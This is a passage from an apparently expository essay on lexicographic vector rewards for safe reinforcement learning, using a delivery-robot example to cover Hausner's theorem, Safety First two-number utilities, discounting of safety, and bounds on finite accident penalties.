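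Two differences belong to the same class if neither is infinitely larger than the other. Given completeness, transitivity and independence, the classes can be ranked from largest to smallest. The robot's three outcomes produce two classes. The larger class contains the differences between B and C and between A and C, which both involve an injury. The smaller class contains the difference between A and B, which involves only speed.

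Each class then supplies one component of the utility, measured in units of a chosen difference from that class. For another difference D in the same class, the component is the number α for which D minus α units is either zero or infinitely smaller than the unit. Any nonzero remainder belongs to a smaller class and is measured the same way, using that class's unit.

For the robot, let the first unit be the difference between B and C, and the second unit the difference between A and B. The difference between A and C is then one first unit plus one second unit. If C has utility (0, 0), then B has (1, 0) and A has (1, 1).

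The measuring ends if there are finitely many classes, but with infinitely many the remainders may never run out, and a proof is needed that the units and components can be chosen consistently. Hausner and Wendel's *Ordered vector spaces* (1952) supplied the necessary result. Nakamura describes Hausner's method as nonconstructive. Hausner's general proof doesn't give a designer a list of questions about gambles, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern recipe does. In 1971 Peter Fishburn published a more direct derivation, *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, which uses classes of preference intervals to account for the hierarchy of priorities.

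*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) sketches a simpler, geometric proof for finitely many outcomes. With the robot's three outcomes, the lotteries fill a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. The first utility divides the triangle into parallel lines, each with a different chance of injury. The second utility ranks the points along each line, which completes the ranking. In general, lotteries over n outcomes have n − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Each utility that separates lotteries still tied reduces the dimension of the tied sets by at least one, so n − 1 components are always enough.

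### Which rescalings preserve the order

The designer can choose the zero point and unit of a single-number utility, and has more freedom with a vector utility. If u has d components, then Mu + b represents the same preferences for any vector b and any lower-triangular matrix M (one with zeros above the diagonal) whose diagonal entries are positive. When d is the smallest number of components that can represent the preferences, every d-component utility that represents them has this form.

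The pair (s, v), the chance of avoiding injury and the expected value, is another scale for the robot's outcomes. The two scales are related by

s = u₁
v = u₁ + 9u₂

so M has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 9).

| Outcome | (u₁, u₂) | (s, v) |
|---|---|---|
| A, ten minutes | (1, 1) | (1, 10) |
| B, thirty minutes | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| C, injury | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The second component v contains a share of the first priority, u₁, but this doesn't change how the robot ranks lotteries. The robot uses v only when two lotteries tie on s. Those lotteries also tie on u₁, so the share adds the same amount to v for both.

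Adding any multiple of s to v preserves the robot's preferences, but adding even a small multiple of v to s can change them. Suppose the designer adds 0.01v to s. The first components of A, B and C become 1.1, 1.01 and 0, and the robot now prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B whenever the chance of injury is below about 8.2 per cent. Adding a smaller multiple of v works like a larger finite penalty, which lowers this limit but never to zero. The zero in the top right corner of M prevents any of v from being added to s.

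The same reasoning works for longer vectors. If two vectors first differ in component k, they still agree in every earlier component after multiplication by M. Their difference in component k is multiplied by the k-th diagonal entry of M, which is positive, so the same vector still ranks higher.

The second number for C therefore has no meaning on its own. If we replace v with v + 100s − 100, A is still worth 10 and B is still worth 1, but C is worth −100 instead of 0, and the preferences stay the same. So a designer with a strict priority has no answer to how many minutes of delay an injury is worth, and any number given for it is a convention.

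Some theorists prefer to keep utility as one number and enlarge the number system instead. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* mentions this option alongside vectors. Let H be greater than every ordinary number but still obey the usual rules of arithmetic, so that half of H is less than H. If an injury costs H, the gamble between A and C is worth 10(1−ε) − εH, which is below 1 for every ordinary positive ε and falls as ε rises. With an ordinary infinite penalty, the value would not fall as ε rises, because half of infinity is still infinity. A program that used H would have to store H's coefficient separately from the ordinary remainder, so it would still be storing a vector.

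### A vector reward for each step

Hausner's theorem treats trajectories as unrelated outcomes, just as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does. To get a Markov reward, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness. If the preferences have a finite number d of priorities, the four axioms hold exactly when the utility, scaled to be the zero vector for the empty trajectory, obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h).

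Here r(t) is a reward vector for step t, and Γ(t) is either a lower-triangular matrix with a positive diagonal or the zero matrix. Shakerinava and colleagues call a decision problem with such rewards a lexicographic MDP.

The argument is the same as for single numbers, except that two utilities for the same preferences can now differ by a triangular matrix, Γ(t), and a constant vector, r(t).

The zero matrix is allowed because this version of memorylessness requires each step either to preserve the ranking of futures or to make all futures equally good. The second option is an exception for steps that end an episode, which the earlier version of the axiom excluded. But the episode has to end for every priority at once. A designer might want speed to stop counting at the end of the robot's shift, while injuries on the way back to the depot continue to count. Two futures that tie on safety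 and differ in speed would then be unequal before the end of the shift and equal after it, while futures that differ in safety would still be unequal. The axiom rules this out, but the designer can approximate it by giving speed a tiny positive factor after the shift.

The diagonal of Γ(t) contains a discount factor for each priority, and these factors may differ. If the factor is 1 for safety and 0.9 for speed, an injury next week is as bad as an injury today, but a delay next week matters less than a delay today. Different discount factors prevent a Markov reward from representing a sum of objectives such as work and play. Strict priority avoids this problem because the agent never weighs one objective against the other, so discounting one of them faster cannot reverse a preference.

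The entries below the diagonal are less familiar, and Shakerinava and colleagues note that earlier work on lexicographic rewards typically set them to 0. Suppose the robot's first priority is to deliver as many medicine parcels as possible, and its second is to earn good ratings. Loading a cool box costs 3 rating points for the delay but adds 2 points for each medicine parcel delivered afterwards. For this step, r(t) is (0, −3) and Γ(t) has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). The result depends on what follows:

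| Medicine parcels still to come | Utility with the cool box | Utility without it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | Leave the box |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | Load the box |

The box never changes how many parcels arrive, so the choice between loading it and leaving it depends on ratings. The 2 in the matrix represents how much the box's effect on ratings depends on parcels, the first priority. The 2 matters only for this choice. Once the box is on board, the 2 no longer affects which future is best, because futures that tie on parcels all get the same bonus.

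Shakerinava and colleagues also prove a second theorem, with temporal γ-indifference in place of memorylessness. They use a version of the axiom in which γ is the same for every step, and the matrix shrinks to that one number:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γu(h).

The proof starts from the indifference between two gambles used in the scalar case, sets one of the futures to the empty trajectory, and takes the result one component at a time.

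Once γ may vary from step to step, memorylessness and γ-indifference are nearly the same condition for utilities that are single numbers, but not for vectors. γ-indifference requires every priority to have the same discount factor, even if that factor varies by step, so it excludes the cool box and any designer who discounts delays but not injuries. Memorylessness seems the better axiom for strict priorities, since there is no obvious reason to discount safety and speed at the same rate.

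### How many priorities there can be

Shakerinava and colleagues first stated the theorem without the condition that the number of priorities is finite. The May 2025 version of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses a finite d in its statement of Hausner's theorem and in both theorems about sequences, as if the axioms guaranteed it. According to Nakamura, Hausner's axioms yield a utility with infinitely many components in general, and Hausner noted that finitely many suffice if the space of lotteries has finitely many dimensions. Here the space has infinitely many dimensions, because there are infinitely many trajectories even if the robot has only one possible step.

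That one-step case is enough to show that a finite d can fail. Let the robot's only step be t, so that a trajectory is fully described by its length: 0, 1, 2 and so on. Consider lotteries over finitely many lengths. To compare two of them, find the greatest length at which their probabilities differ, and prefer the lottery with the higher probability there. For example:

| Length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
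|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under P | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability under Q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

P and Q agree at length 3 and differ at length 2, where Q has the higher probability, so Q is better.

This ranking satisfies all the axioms of the sequential theorem. It is complete because two different lotteries have a greatest length at which they differ, and it is transitive for the same reason that dictionary order is. Mixing both lotteries with a third multiplies every difference in probability by the same positive number, so independence holds. Putting t in front of everything adds 1 to every length. The greatest length at which P and Q differ moves from 2 to 3, and Q still ranks higher, so memorylessness holds.

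For every n, any chance of going from n steps to n + 1 outweighs an almost certain chance of going from n − 1 to n, so the first difference is infinitely larger than the second. A vector with d components can distinguish at most d such classes of difference, so no finite d is enough. There is also no highest priority, because every priority has another above it.

A more natural example is a robot whose first priority is not to break down at once, whose second is not to break down after one step, and so on. Of two lotteries, it prefers the one with the lower probability of stopping at the smallest length where they differ. This ranking also satisfies all four axioms and needs infinitely many components. It works even for lotteries over infinitely many lengths, because there is always a smallest length at which two different lotteries differ.

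McCarthy and colleagues state the general theorem so that it covers both rankings. Any ordered set can index the components, provided that any two different utility vectors have a first component in which they differ. They also show that the priorities can have any kind of order, including one in which there is another priority between any two.

The matrices also need correcting. A triangular matrix with a positive diagonal keeps each difference in its own class, but in the one-step example, putting t in front turns the difference between one and two steps into the difference between two and three, which belongs to a higher class. In the corrected sequential theorem, the utility may have infinitely many components, and each Γ(t) is either zero or a linear map that preserves the strict lexicographic order of utilities. With finitely many priorities, no shift is possible, because d ordered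 priorities can be matched with themselves in order in only one way. Γ(t) must then be triangular, as Shakerinava and colleagues state.

The abstract of Shakerinava and colleagues' 2025 NeurIPS paper describes Hausner's utilities as vectors "of arbitrary dimension". This fits the general theorem as long as "arbitrary" includes infinite dimension.

A designer who wants to guarantee finitely many priorities can add Nakamura's axiom, which forbids any chain of n + 2 lotteries, ordered from best to worst, in which each drop is infinitely larger than the next. Preferences satisfy this axiom and the other three exactly when n components are enough to represent them. For n = 1, the axiom is a form of the Archimedean axiom. The one-step example violates it for every n, because the lengths n + 1, n, n − 1, ..., 0 form such a chain.

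Limiting the length of trajectories also works. If the one-step robot can take at most 20 steps, there are 21 outcomes, and its ranking needs exactly 20 components, the maximum under Blume and colleagues' bound.

Temporal γ-indifference gives a much better bound when there are finitely many kinds of step. Under the discounted theorem, the utility of a trajectory is

r(t₁) + γr(t₂) + γ²r(t₃) + …

so every utility is a weighted sum of the reward vectors for single steps. With k kinds of step there are only k such vectors, and they span at most k dimensions, so k priorities are enough. The robot with 40 possible steps needs at most 40, however long it runs. The same bound holds if γ depends on the step. For the robot with a single kind of step, the bound is 1, which means that γ-indifference brings continuity back without anyone assuming it. With infinitely many kinds of step, the number of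 priorities can again be infinite.

The mistake about d probably does little harm in practice, because a designer usually begins with a short list of priorities and the triangular formula is correct for any such list. But the axioms alone do not ensure that the list is short, or even finite.

### Vectors with limits instead of an order

Vector rewards can also specify goals without ranking their components. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Shuwa Miura sets a lower limit on the expected return from each component and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets every limit. For the robot that should use a different signal at each of two gates, separate limits on bells and flashes are enough.

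Miura proves that suitable limits exist exactly when no unacceptable policy has the same visit counts as a mixture of acceptable ones. One component per unacceptable policy is then enough, and fewer often suffice because a single limit can exclude several policies. For policies that choose a fixed action in each state, this condition fails only when an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical visit counts, because the visit counts of such a policy are never a mixture of different visit counts.

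An ordered vector, like a single number, cannot separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones at the two gates, because the two groups have equal combined returns. Limits avoid this problem by violating independence, as Miura recognises. Independence implies that a coin toss between two equally bad policies is exactly as bad as either. Always ringing and always flashing are both unacceptable, but a robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them averages as many bells as flashes, which meets both limits.

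## The two-number reward for a single infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem sets no limit on how many numbers a utility may need, but a designer whose only strict priority is to avoid one terrible outcome needs just two. Shakerinava and colleagues prove this by keeping continuity for every choice that doesn't involve the terrible outcome and assuming Safety First for the rest.

### From Safety First to a pair of numbers

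Let C again be a badly hurt pedestrian, and call a lottery safe if it has no chance of C. The assumptions are:

- Completeness, transitivity and independence hold for all lotteries.
- Continuity holds among safe lotteries.
- At least two safe outcomes differ in value.
- Safety First: any lottery with a positive chance of C is worse than every safe lottery.

Safe lotteries satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so an ordinary utility function u ranks them. The designer can still say how many minutes of delay are as bad as a scuffed parcel. The next step is to rank the lotteries that carry some risk.

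We can write every lottery as [α, p], where α is the probability of safety and p is a safe lottery, which describes what happens if nobody gets hurt. For example, if the robot hurts someone with probability 1/3, delivers in ten minutes with probability 1/2 and delivers in thirty minutes with probability 1/6, then α is 2/3, and p gives ten minutes with probability 3/4 and thirty minutes with probability 1/4.

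Safety First only compares a risky lottery with a safe one, but independence extends it to two risky ones. If α is greater than β, [α, p] and [β, q] both contain at least a 1 − α chance of C. Cancelling that shared chance leaves p, which is safe, against a lottery with a 1 − β/α chance of C, so [α, p] is better. If α and β are equal and positive, cancelling the shared chance of C leaves p against q, so [α, p] is better than [β, q] exactly when p is better than q. If both are 0, the two lotteries are the same.

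To express this rule as a utility, give each safe outcome o the vector (0, u(o)) and give C the vector (−1, 0). The expected utility of [α, p] is then

first number: α × 0 + (1 − α) × (−1) = α − 1
second number: α × u(p) + (1 − α) × 0 = αu(p).

Suppose the robot can follow a careful policy or a fast one:

| Policy | Chance of safety | Earnings if safe | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.999 | 1 | (−0.001, 0.999) |
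| Fast | 0.998 | 1,000 | (−0.002, 998) |

The careful policy wins because −0.001 is greater than −0.002. It would still win if the fast policy earned a million.

The second number is strictly α times the expected utility given safety, though Shakerinava and colleagues describe it without the factor α. The factor never affects a comparison, because the second number counts only when the two values of α are equal. It is included so that the utility of a random choice between policies is the average of their utilities. Suppose the robot tosses a coin between a policy that is certainly safe and earns 10, and one that is safe half the time and earns 2 when it is. The toss is safe with probability 0.75, and its average earnings when safe are about 7.33, whereas the average of 10 and 2 is 6. The product αu(p) is 10 for the first policy and 1 for the second. These average to 5.5, which matches the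 product for the toss, 0.75 × 7.33.

### What counts as the unsafe outcome

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld had already used a similar ordering in automated planning. Their paper *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* considers a team planning to climb Mount Everest. An infinite penalty for death would make all risky plans tie, so the paper ranks plans first by the probability of reaching the goal and then by the expected cost of the successful attempts. Plans with no chance of success tie.

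In that ordering, a climber who stays at home scores 0 on the first number because they never reach the summit, the same as one who is sure to die on the way. Under Safety First, by contrast, with death as C, staying at home beats every attempt that carries any risk of death. The designer must decide whether C should include failing at the task as well as the injury.

*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) gives a grid example in which putting safety first changes the agent's route. One route gives the agent a 0.8 probability of both obeying a safety rule and completing its task, and another gives it 0.64. An agent that treats "safe and successful" as a single goal takes the first route, but one that puts the safety rule first takes the second because that route is less likely to break the rule.

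### The recursion for sequences

For trajectories, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness. Each step t then has an ordinary reward r(t) and a positive multiplier γ(t). If t hurts nobody and does not end the task, putting it in front of a trajectory h gives

u₁(t·h) = u₁(h)
u₂(t·h) = (1 + u₁(h))r(t) + γ(t)u₂(h).

A step that hurts someone has utility (−1, 0) whatever comes after it, and a safe final step has utility (0, r(t)).

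The factor 1 + u₁(h) is the probability that the rest of the task is safe, so a reward counts only in cases where nobody gets hurt later. A robot that earns 5 and then hurts someone ends up with (−1, 5 − 5) = (−1, 0), the same as a robot that hurts someone immediately.

In the general formula for vector rewards, this corresponds to the reward (0, r(t)) and a matrix Γ(t) with the rows (1, 0) and (r(t), γ(t)). The designer can't choose the first column, because every unsafe trajectory has utility (−1, 0) and must keep that utility when t is put in front of it. For the first number to stay at −1, the top left entry must be 1. For the second number to stay at 0, the entry below it must be r(t), to cancel the reward. The multiplier for safety is therefore exactly 1, while the multiplier for rewards, γ(t), can be smaller.

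Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the formula on a grid where the agent always moves where it chooses, but chance affects what happens on each square. For a four-step path across such a grid, with a multiplier of 0.9 for rewards, the calculation works backwards from the end, where the probability of safety is 1 and the second number is 0. If a step has reward r and injury probability q, and the rest of the path has safety probability α and second number v, then the path from that step on has safety probability (1 − q)α and second number (1 − q)(αr + 0.9v).

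| Step | Reward | Chance of injury | Safety from here on | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.8 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 9) = 7.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 × 2 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.92 |

The whole path has utility (−0.28, 7.92). As a check, the discounted rewards along a safe trip add up to 2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 7.29 = 11, and 0.72 × 11 = 7.92. Swapping the two risks, so that the 0.2 risk comes last, changes neither number. Any path with a safety above 0.72 is better than this one, even if it earns nothing.

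Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, derived essentially the same recursion for undiscounted costs, with reaching a goal as the first priority. One example shows why costs should count only on runs that reach the goal. A policy that reaches the goal 95 per cent of the time has an expected cost of 1.1. Another reaches it only 5 per cent of the time, but its expected cost is −0.9 because it collects a small gain on its way to failure. Minimising expected cost selects the second policy. Discounting doesn't reliably solve this problem. In an experiment on a grid whose doors could close permanently, standard algorithms that minimised discounted cost failed to find the policy most likely to reach the goal, even with a discount factor close to 1.

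The two-number model treats all unsafe trajectories as equally bad, so one injury is as bad as ten. Once the robot has hurt someone, it has no reason to stop before it hurts someone else, or to call for help. To avoid this, a designer can make the first number a count, with −1 for each injury. The reward is still lexicographic with two components, but it no longer describes a single infinitely bad outcome.

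### Optimal policies without continuity

With a scalar reward and a discount factor below 1, an MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Stationary means that the policy depends only on the current state, and deterministic means that it assigns one action to each state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for lexicographic MDPs, provided that all the diagonal entries of the matrices Γ(t) are below 1.

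The proof handles one priority at a time, starting with safety as the only reward. By the standard theory, each state has a set of best actions, and a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it uses only those actions. The proof then removes all other actions. Every policy in the smaller problem is equally safe, so the agent can no longer gain speed by giving up safety. The second number may still depend on the first through the entry below the diagonal, but the first number is now the same for all remaining policies, so this dependence only adds a fixed amount to the reward for each step. The remaining problem has an ordinary scalar reward, so the standard theory applies again. With more than two priorities, the process repeats.

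Constrained MDPs, which maximise one expected reward subject to limits on others, lack this property. Their best policy may need to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent starts.

The simple form of the optimal policy therefore does not depend on continuity. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Jonathan Colaço Carr, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup also drop half of independence. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which the environment may depend on the whole past. They assume only completeness, transitivity and consistency, which means that if A is at least as good as B, then mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves A's mixture at least as good as B's. Independence also requires the converse. They prove that, under these assumptions, some deterministic policy is optimal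 after every history that can occur, although the policy may need to remember that history.

The proof works backwards from the last step. Before that step, the agent compares the lotteries that its actions lead to and picks one that is at least as good as the rest. One step earlier, each action leads to a lottery over histories from which the agent will continue optimally. By consistency, replacing a continuation with one that is at least as good never makes the whole lottery worse, so the agent can again pick a best action. The same argument applies to every earlier step.

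One of the paper's examples is a designer who ranks safe lotteries by expected utility, but ranks risky lotteries only by the probability of disaster. (The paper's formula gives a lottery with disaster probability x the score βeˣ, which ranks less risky lotteries higher only if β is negative.) The designer prefers a fast safe delivery to a slow one, but is indifferent between them when each is mixed with the same probability of injury. This violates independence, but consistency still holds, so an optimal policy exists. The pair (α − 1, αu(p)) seems a better guide for a robot that can't eliminate all risk, because this designer's preferences would never give such a robot a reason to hurry.

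Preferences can be complete and transitive but still violate consistency. Suppose a robot will turn into one of two streets at random. The designer wants it to ring its bell as little as possible if there is any chance it will end up in the south street, and as much as possible if it is certain to be in the north street. Before the robot sets off, the best plan is never to ring, but once it has reached the north street, the best plan is to ring constantly. No policy is optimal both before and after the turn. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup prove the general point with an example of this form.

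The paper also gives a condition under which an agent can manage with less memory. Suppose histories of equal length are grouped together when the agent can't tell them apart. An optimal policy exists for that agent exactly when each group has some action that is best after every history in it. The robot that can't remember whether it got a signature doesn't meet this condition, because at the doorstep no single action is best both with and without a signature.

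### A safety multiplier of exactly 1

The theorem about lexicographic MDPs assumes multipliers below 1, but in the two-number model the multiplier for safety is always 1. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover a robot that puts safety first and runs indefinitely. This limitation matters because safety is the main reason for studying these models.

Other results suggest that its conclusion still holds. Teichteil-Königsbuch shows that an optimal stationary policy exists for the safest-then-cheapest criterion without discounting, and Kolobov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their version. In *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020) add an opponent working against the agent, which has a ranked list of objectives, each to reach or avoid certain states. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the agent has an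 optimal deterministic strategy that needs memory only to record which objectives it has already met or violated.

Finding the optimal policy can be harder without discounting. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, the agent can reach the goal with probability 0.95 whether it sets off now or waits one step first. Waiting therefore looks as good as going, but an agent that always waits never arrives. Chatterjee and colleagues face the same problem when a safe loop keeps the agent away from a more important target. Teichteil-Königsbuch's algorithm avoids the problem by assuming that every step has a positive cost.

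The trap does not arise when the first priority is only to avoid injury. Suppose the best achievable probability of never hurting anyone is 0.95, and the robot always chooses an action that preserves this value. After any number of steps, the best achievable probability from the robot's current state still averages 0.95, counting cases where it has already hurt someone as 0. Since that probability never exceeds 1, the robot has been safe so far in at least 95 per cent of cases. This holds however long it runs, so it achieves the best possible safety. If the multipliers for rewards are below 1, the second stage of Shakerinava and colleagues' proof also works, so a finite problem has a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

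But an optimal policy is of little use if every other policy is equally good. Suppose a careful robot has a 1 per cent chance of hurting someone at each step and a careless one has a 2 per cent chance. Their chances of hurting no one for n steps are 0.99ⁿ and 0.98ⁿ, which both approach 0 as n grows. Over an infinite horizon, both robots have utility (−1, 0), and so does a robot that drives straight into a pedestrian. If every action carries at least some fixed risk, all policies tie, so all are optimal. The second number can't break the tie, because it is multiplied by the chance of hurting no one, which is 0.

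*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) discusses a related lack of robustness. A robot that is certain to stay in a safe state has a safety of 1. If the designer overlooked even a tiny chance of leaving that state at each step, its true safety is 0. A designer who estimates risks from data can't rule out an error that small.

### What discounting does to safety

Discounting safety removes the ties and brings the model within the theorem's scope. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, k safe steps are worth 1 − λᵏ, where λ is the discount factor. With λ at 0.99, a robot that stays safe for 500 steps scores about 0.993, so a small risk that takes thousands of steps to materialise hardly affects the score.

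The drawback is that the robot's preferences now depend on when an injury happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, an immediate 10 per cent risk of injury contributes −0.1 to the first number, and an 11 per cent risk one step later contributes −0.099, so the robot prefers the larger, later risk. It even prefers a certain injury in 22 steps, which contributes about −0.098, to an immediate 10 per cent risk. With a factor of 0.99, the same happens at a delay of 230 steps, which is less than four minutes for a robot that takes one step per second.

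This can make the robot postpone a danger until it is far greater. Suppose the robot must cross a road within 20 steps, the risk of hurting someone is 10 per cent now, and that risk grows by a tenth with each step as traffic builds. Each step of delay multiplies the discounted risk by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so waiting always makes it slightly lower. The robot therefore waits until the last moment and crosses with a 67 per cent chance of hurting someone.

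A robot with discounted rewards still never gives up safety for speed, since any injury at any time makes the first number negative. But it violates the assumption that all injuries are equally bad, and therefore also the rule that the lottery with the higher chance of safety is better.

The robot's preference is correct in one situation, when the task ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) points out that a discounted safety value is then exactly the probability of staying safe until the task ends. With a factor of 0.9, the robot has only a 90 per cent chance of facing the later risk, which makes the overall risk 9.9 per cent. If the robot is certain to face that risk, discounting amounts to a wrong assumption about how long the task will last.

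Some researchers use eventual discounting, which applies the discount factor only when the agent visits a state that counts towards the goal, instead of at every time step. *DeepLTL* (2024) gives an example with two actions, one of which leads to a dead end with probability 0.01. Ordinary discounting favours that action even though it is less likely to satisfy the specification, and eventual discounting corrects the choice. But if the goal is never to hurt anyone, every safe step counts towards it, so the factor applies at every step, as in ordinary discounting.

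### Why a finite horizon helps

If the task instead has a fixed number of steps, the designer doesn't need to discount safety, because the first number can't fall below −1 and the calculation has a definite end. An injury at step 90 is then as bad as one at step 1, so the robot prefers a 10 per cent risk to an 11 per cent risk regardless of which comes first, and the robot at the crossing goes at once.

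The ties also disappear, since over 100 steps the careful robot is safe with probability 0.37 and the careless one with probability 0.13. As long as the risk at each step is below 1, some chance of safety remains, and we can still use the second number to choose between equally safe policies. A small error in the estimated risk has only a small effect. Overlooking a one-in-a-million risk at each of 100 steps changes the probability of safety by about one in ten thousand.

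The theorem about consistent preferences applies here without any condition on multipliers. One of its examples gives one expected utility strict priority and uses a second only to break ties. But the optimal policy may depend on how many steps remain, and in that case it is stationary only if the state includes a clock.

The designer must also choose the horizon, and the choice can change which policy is safer. Suppose one route has a 5 per cent risk at the start and none afterwards, while another has a 0.1 per cent risk at every step. The second route is safer for tasks of up to 51 steps, and the first is safer for longer ones. Nothing after the horizon counts, so if the horizon is the end of the robot's shift, the reward does not penalise the robot for leaving a parcel where someone will trip over it the next morning.

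For a robot with no natural stopping time, the designer could use Bowling and colleagues' rule for endless tasks, which ranks one policy above another if it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. The careful robot is ahead of the careless one at every horizon, and the route with the single early risk is ahead from step 52 on. The rule therefore ranks both pairs correctly without discounting injuries.

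## When a large finite penalty does the same work

Many designers who want safety to come first still use a single reward with a large penalty for accidents. In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, this can work as well as a strict priority, because any penalty above a certain size leads to the same best policy. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed.

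### How large the weight must be

Suppose a finite MDP has one reward for safety and another for speed, with the same discount factor below 1. Let S(π) and V(π) be the expected returns of a policy π on safety and speed. If the designer multiplies the safety reward by a weight w and adds the speed reward, the combined reward has expected return wS(π) + V(π).

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies. Unless they are all equally safe, there is a smallest positive difference in S between two of them. Call it δ, and let B be the difference between the highest and the lowest V. Let π* be the best policy under the strict priority and π any less safe deterministic policy. Since π* is better on safety by at least δ and worse on speed by at most B,

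[wS(π*) + V(π*)] − [wS(π) + V(π)] ≥ wδ − B.

The right-hand side is positive whenever w is above B/δ. A policy exactly as safe as π* can't be faster, because π* is the fastest of the safest policies. So π* also has the highest weighted return.

Random policies don't change this. The visit counts of a random policy are a mixture of those of deterministic policies, so its weighted return is an average of their weighted returns. It reaches the maximum only if every policy in the mixture is already optimal under the strict priority. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves more generally that randomness gives no advantage in lexicographic optimisation when every payoff has a finite expected value under every strategy, though it can matter for some payoffs without this property.

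For example, a robot that earns between 0 and 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 has a B of at most 100. If two policies can differ in safety by as little as one in a million, the weight must exceed B/δ, which is 100 million. With a discount factor of 0.9999, B rises to 10,000 and the weight must exceed 10 billion.

In principle δ can be far smaller than one in a million. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a lower bound on a similar quantity, the gap between the values of two actions, in MDPs whose transition probabilities are uncertain. The bound is 1/((2N)! × C²ᴺ), where N reflects the size of the problem and C the size of the numbers in it. With N = 5 and C = 100, this is about one in 4 × 10²⁶. A finite weight therefore always exists, but a general guarantee of this kind doesn't give designers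 a usable one.

B/δ is often much larger than necessary. The weight only has to exceed the largest ratio of speed gained to safety lost when a less safe policy replaces π*. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a certain corner, and taking it fast gains 10 but adds 0.1 to the chance of an injury there. From the depot, the extra risk is one in 10 billion, so if B is 100, B/δ is a trillion. But the expected gain is only 10 in a billion, so the ratio is 100, and any weight above 100 makes the robot slow down at the corner.

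### The same best policy, but a different ranking

With a weight above B/δ, the single reward also puts all the deterministic policies in the right order, because δ is the smallest gap between any two of them. It still misranks some random ones. Suppose the weight is 200 million and the robot has three deterministic policies:

| Policy | Safety | Earnings | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 1 | 100 | 200,000,100 |
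| Slow | 1 | 0 | 200,000,000 |
| Hasty | 0.999999 | 100 | 199,999,900 |

The policies rank in the same order as under the strict priority. But if the robot chooses at random each morning, taking the hasty policy with probability 0.2 and the brisk one otherwise, it scores 200,000,060. This is higher than the slow policy's score, even though the random choice is less safe. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, no larger weight removes every such case.

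The misranking has no effect if training finds the brisk policy. But if training stops early, the robot may have to use one of the other policies, and the single reward can then favour the less safe one.

### Formulas for the penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a bound of the same shape for tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. If rewards lie between R_min and R_max, a penalty is large enough when it exceeds

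(R_max − R_min) × D / C.

D is the longest expected time to finish, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. D times the range of rewards limits how far two returns can differ, so this product takes the place of B. C, called controllability, takes the place of δ. For each pair of policies, there is a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs.

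Their main example has four states and a number p that controls how often an action misfires. In it, C is the absolute value of 1 − 2p. The factor 1/C is therefore 1 when actions never misfire and 50 when p is 0.49, and it grows without limit as p approaches one half.

The formula needs a small fix, because C is 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe in every state. Such policies are common, and the choice between them should depend on speed. Counting only positive differences fixes the problem.

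Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task's rewards. This is too strong, because the formula gives a penalty that is enough in the worst case, and some tasks need less. Suppose an agent chooses once between a goal worth 1 and an unsafe state, and rewards range from −1 to 1. The formula gives a penalty of more than 2, but a penalty of 1.5 also works, since the agent prefers the goal anyway.

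Delay can make the necessary penalty large even when nothing is random. A robot sliding on ice towards a kerb, for example, may be unable to stop even though it hasn't hit anyone yet. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems in which failure follows within T steps of becoming unavoidable. It proves that some finite penalty, and every larger one, makes every optimal controller both safe and the best of the safe ones. With a discount factor γ, a penalty T steps away counts for only γᵀ of its size, so the designer has to divide the penalty by γᵀ to compensate.

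If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the worst case of their formula gives these figures:

| Longest delay before failure | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | about 23 |
| 50 steps | about 2,150 |
| 100 steps | about 418,000 |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses similar reasoning but applies a penalty on every step after the failure. For a delay of ten steps, a penalty of about 1.9 per step is enough, though the required penalty still grows exponentially with the delay.

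### Where the bound fails

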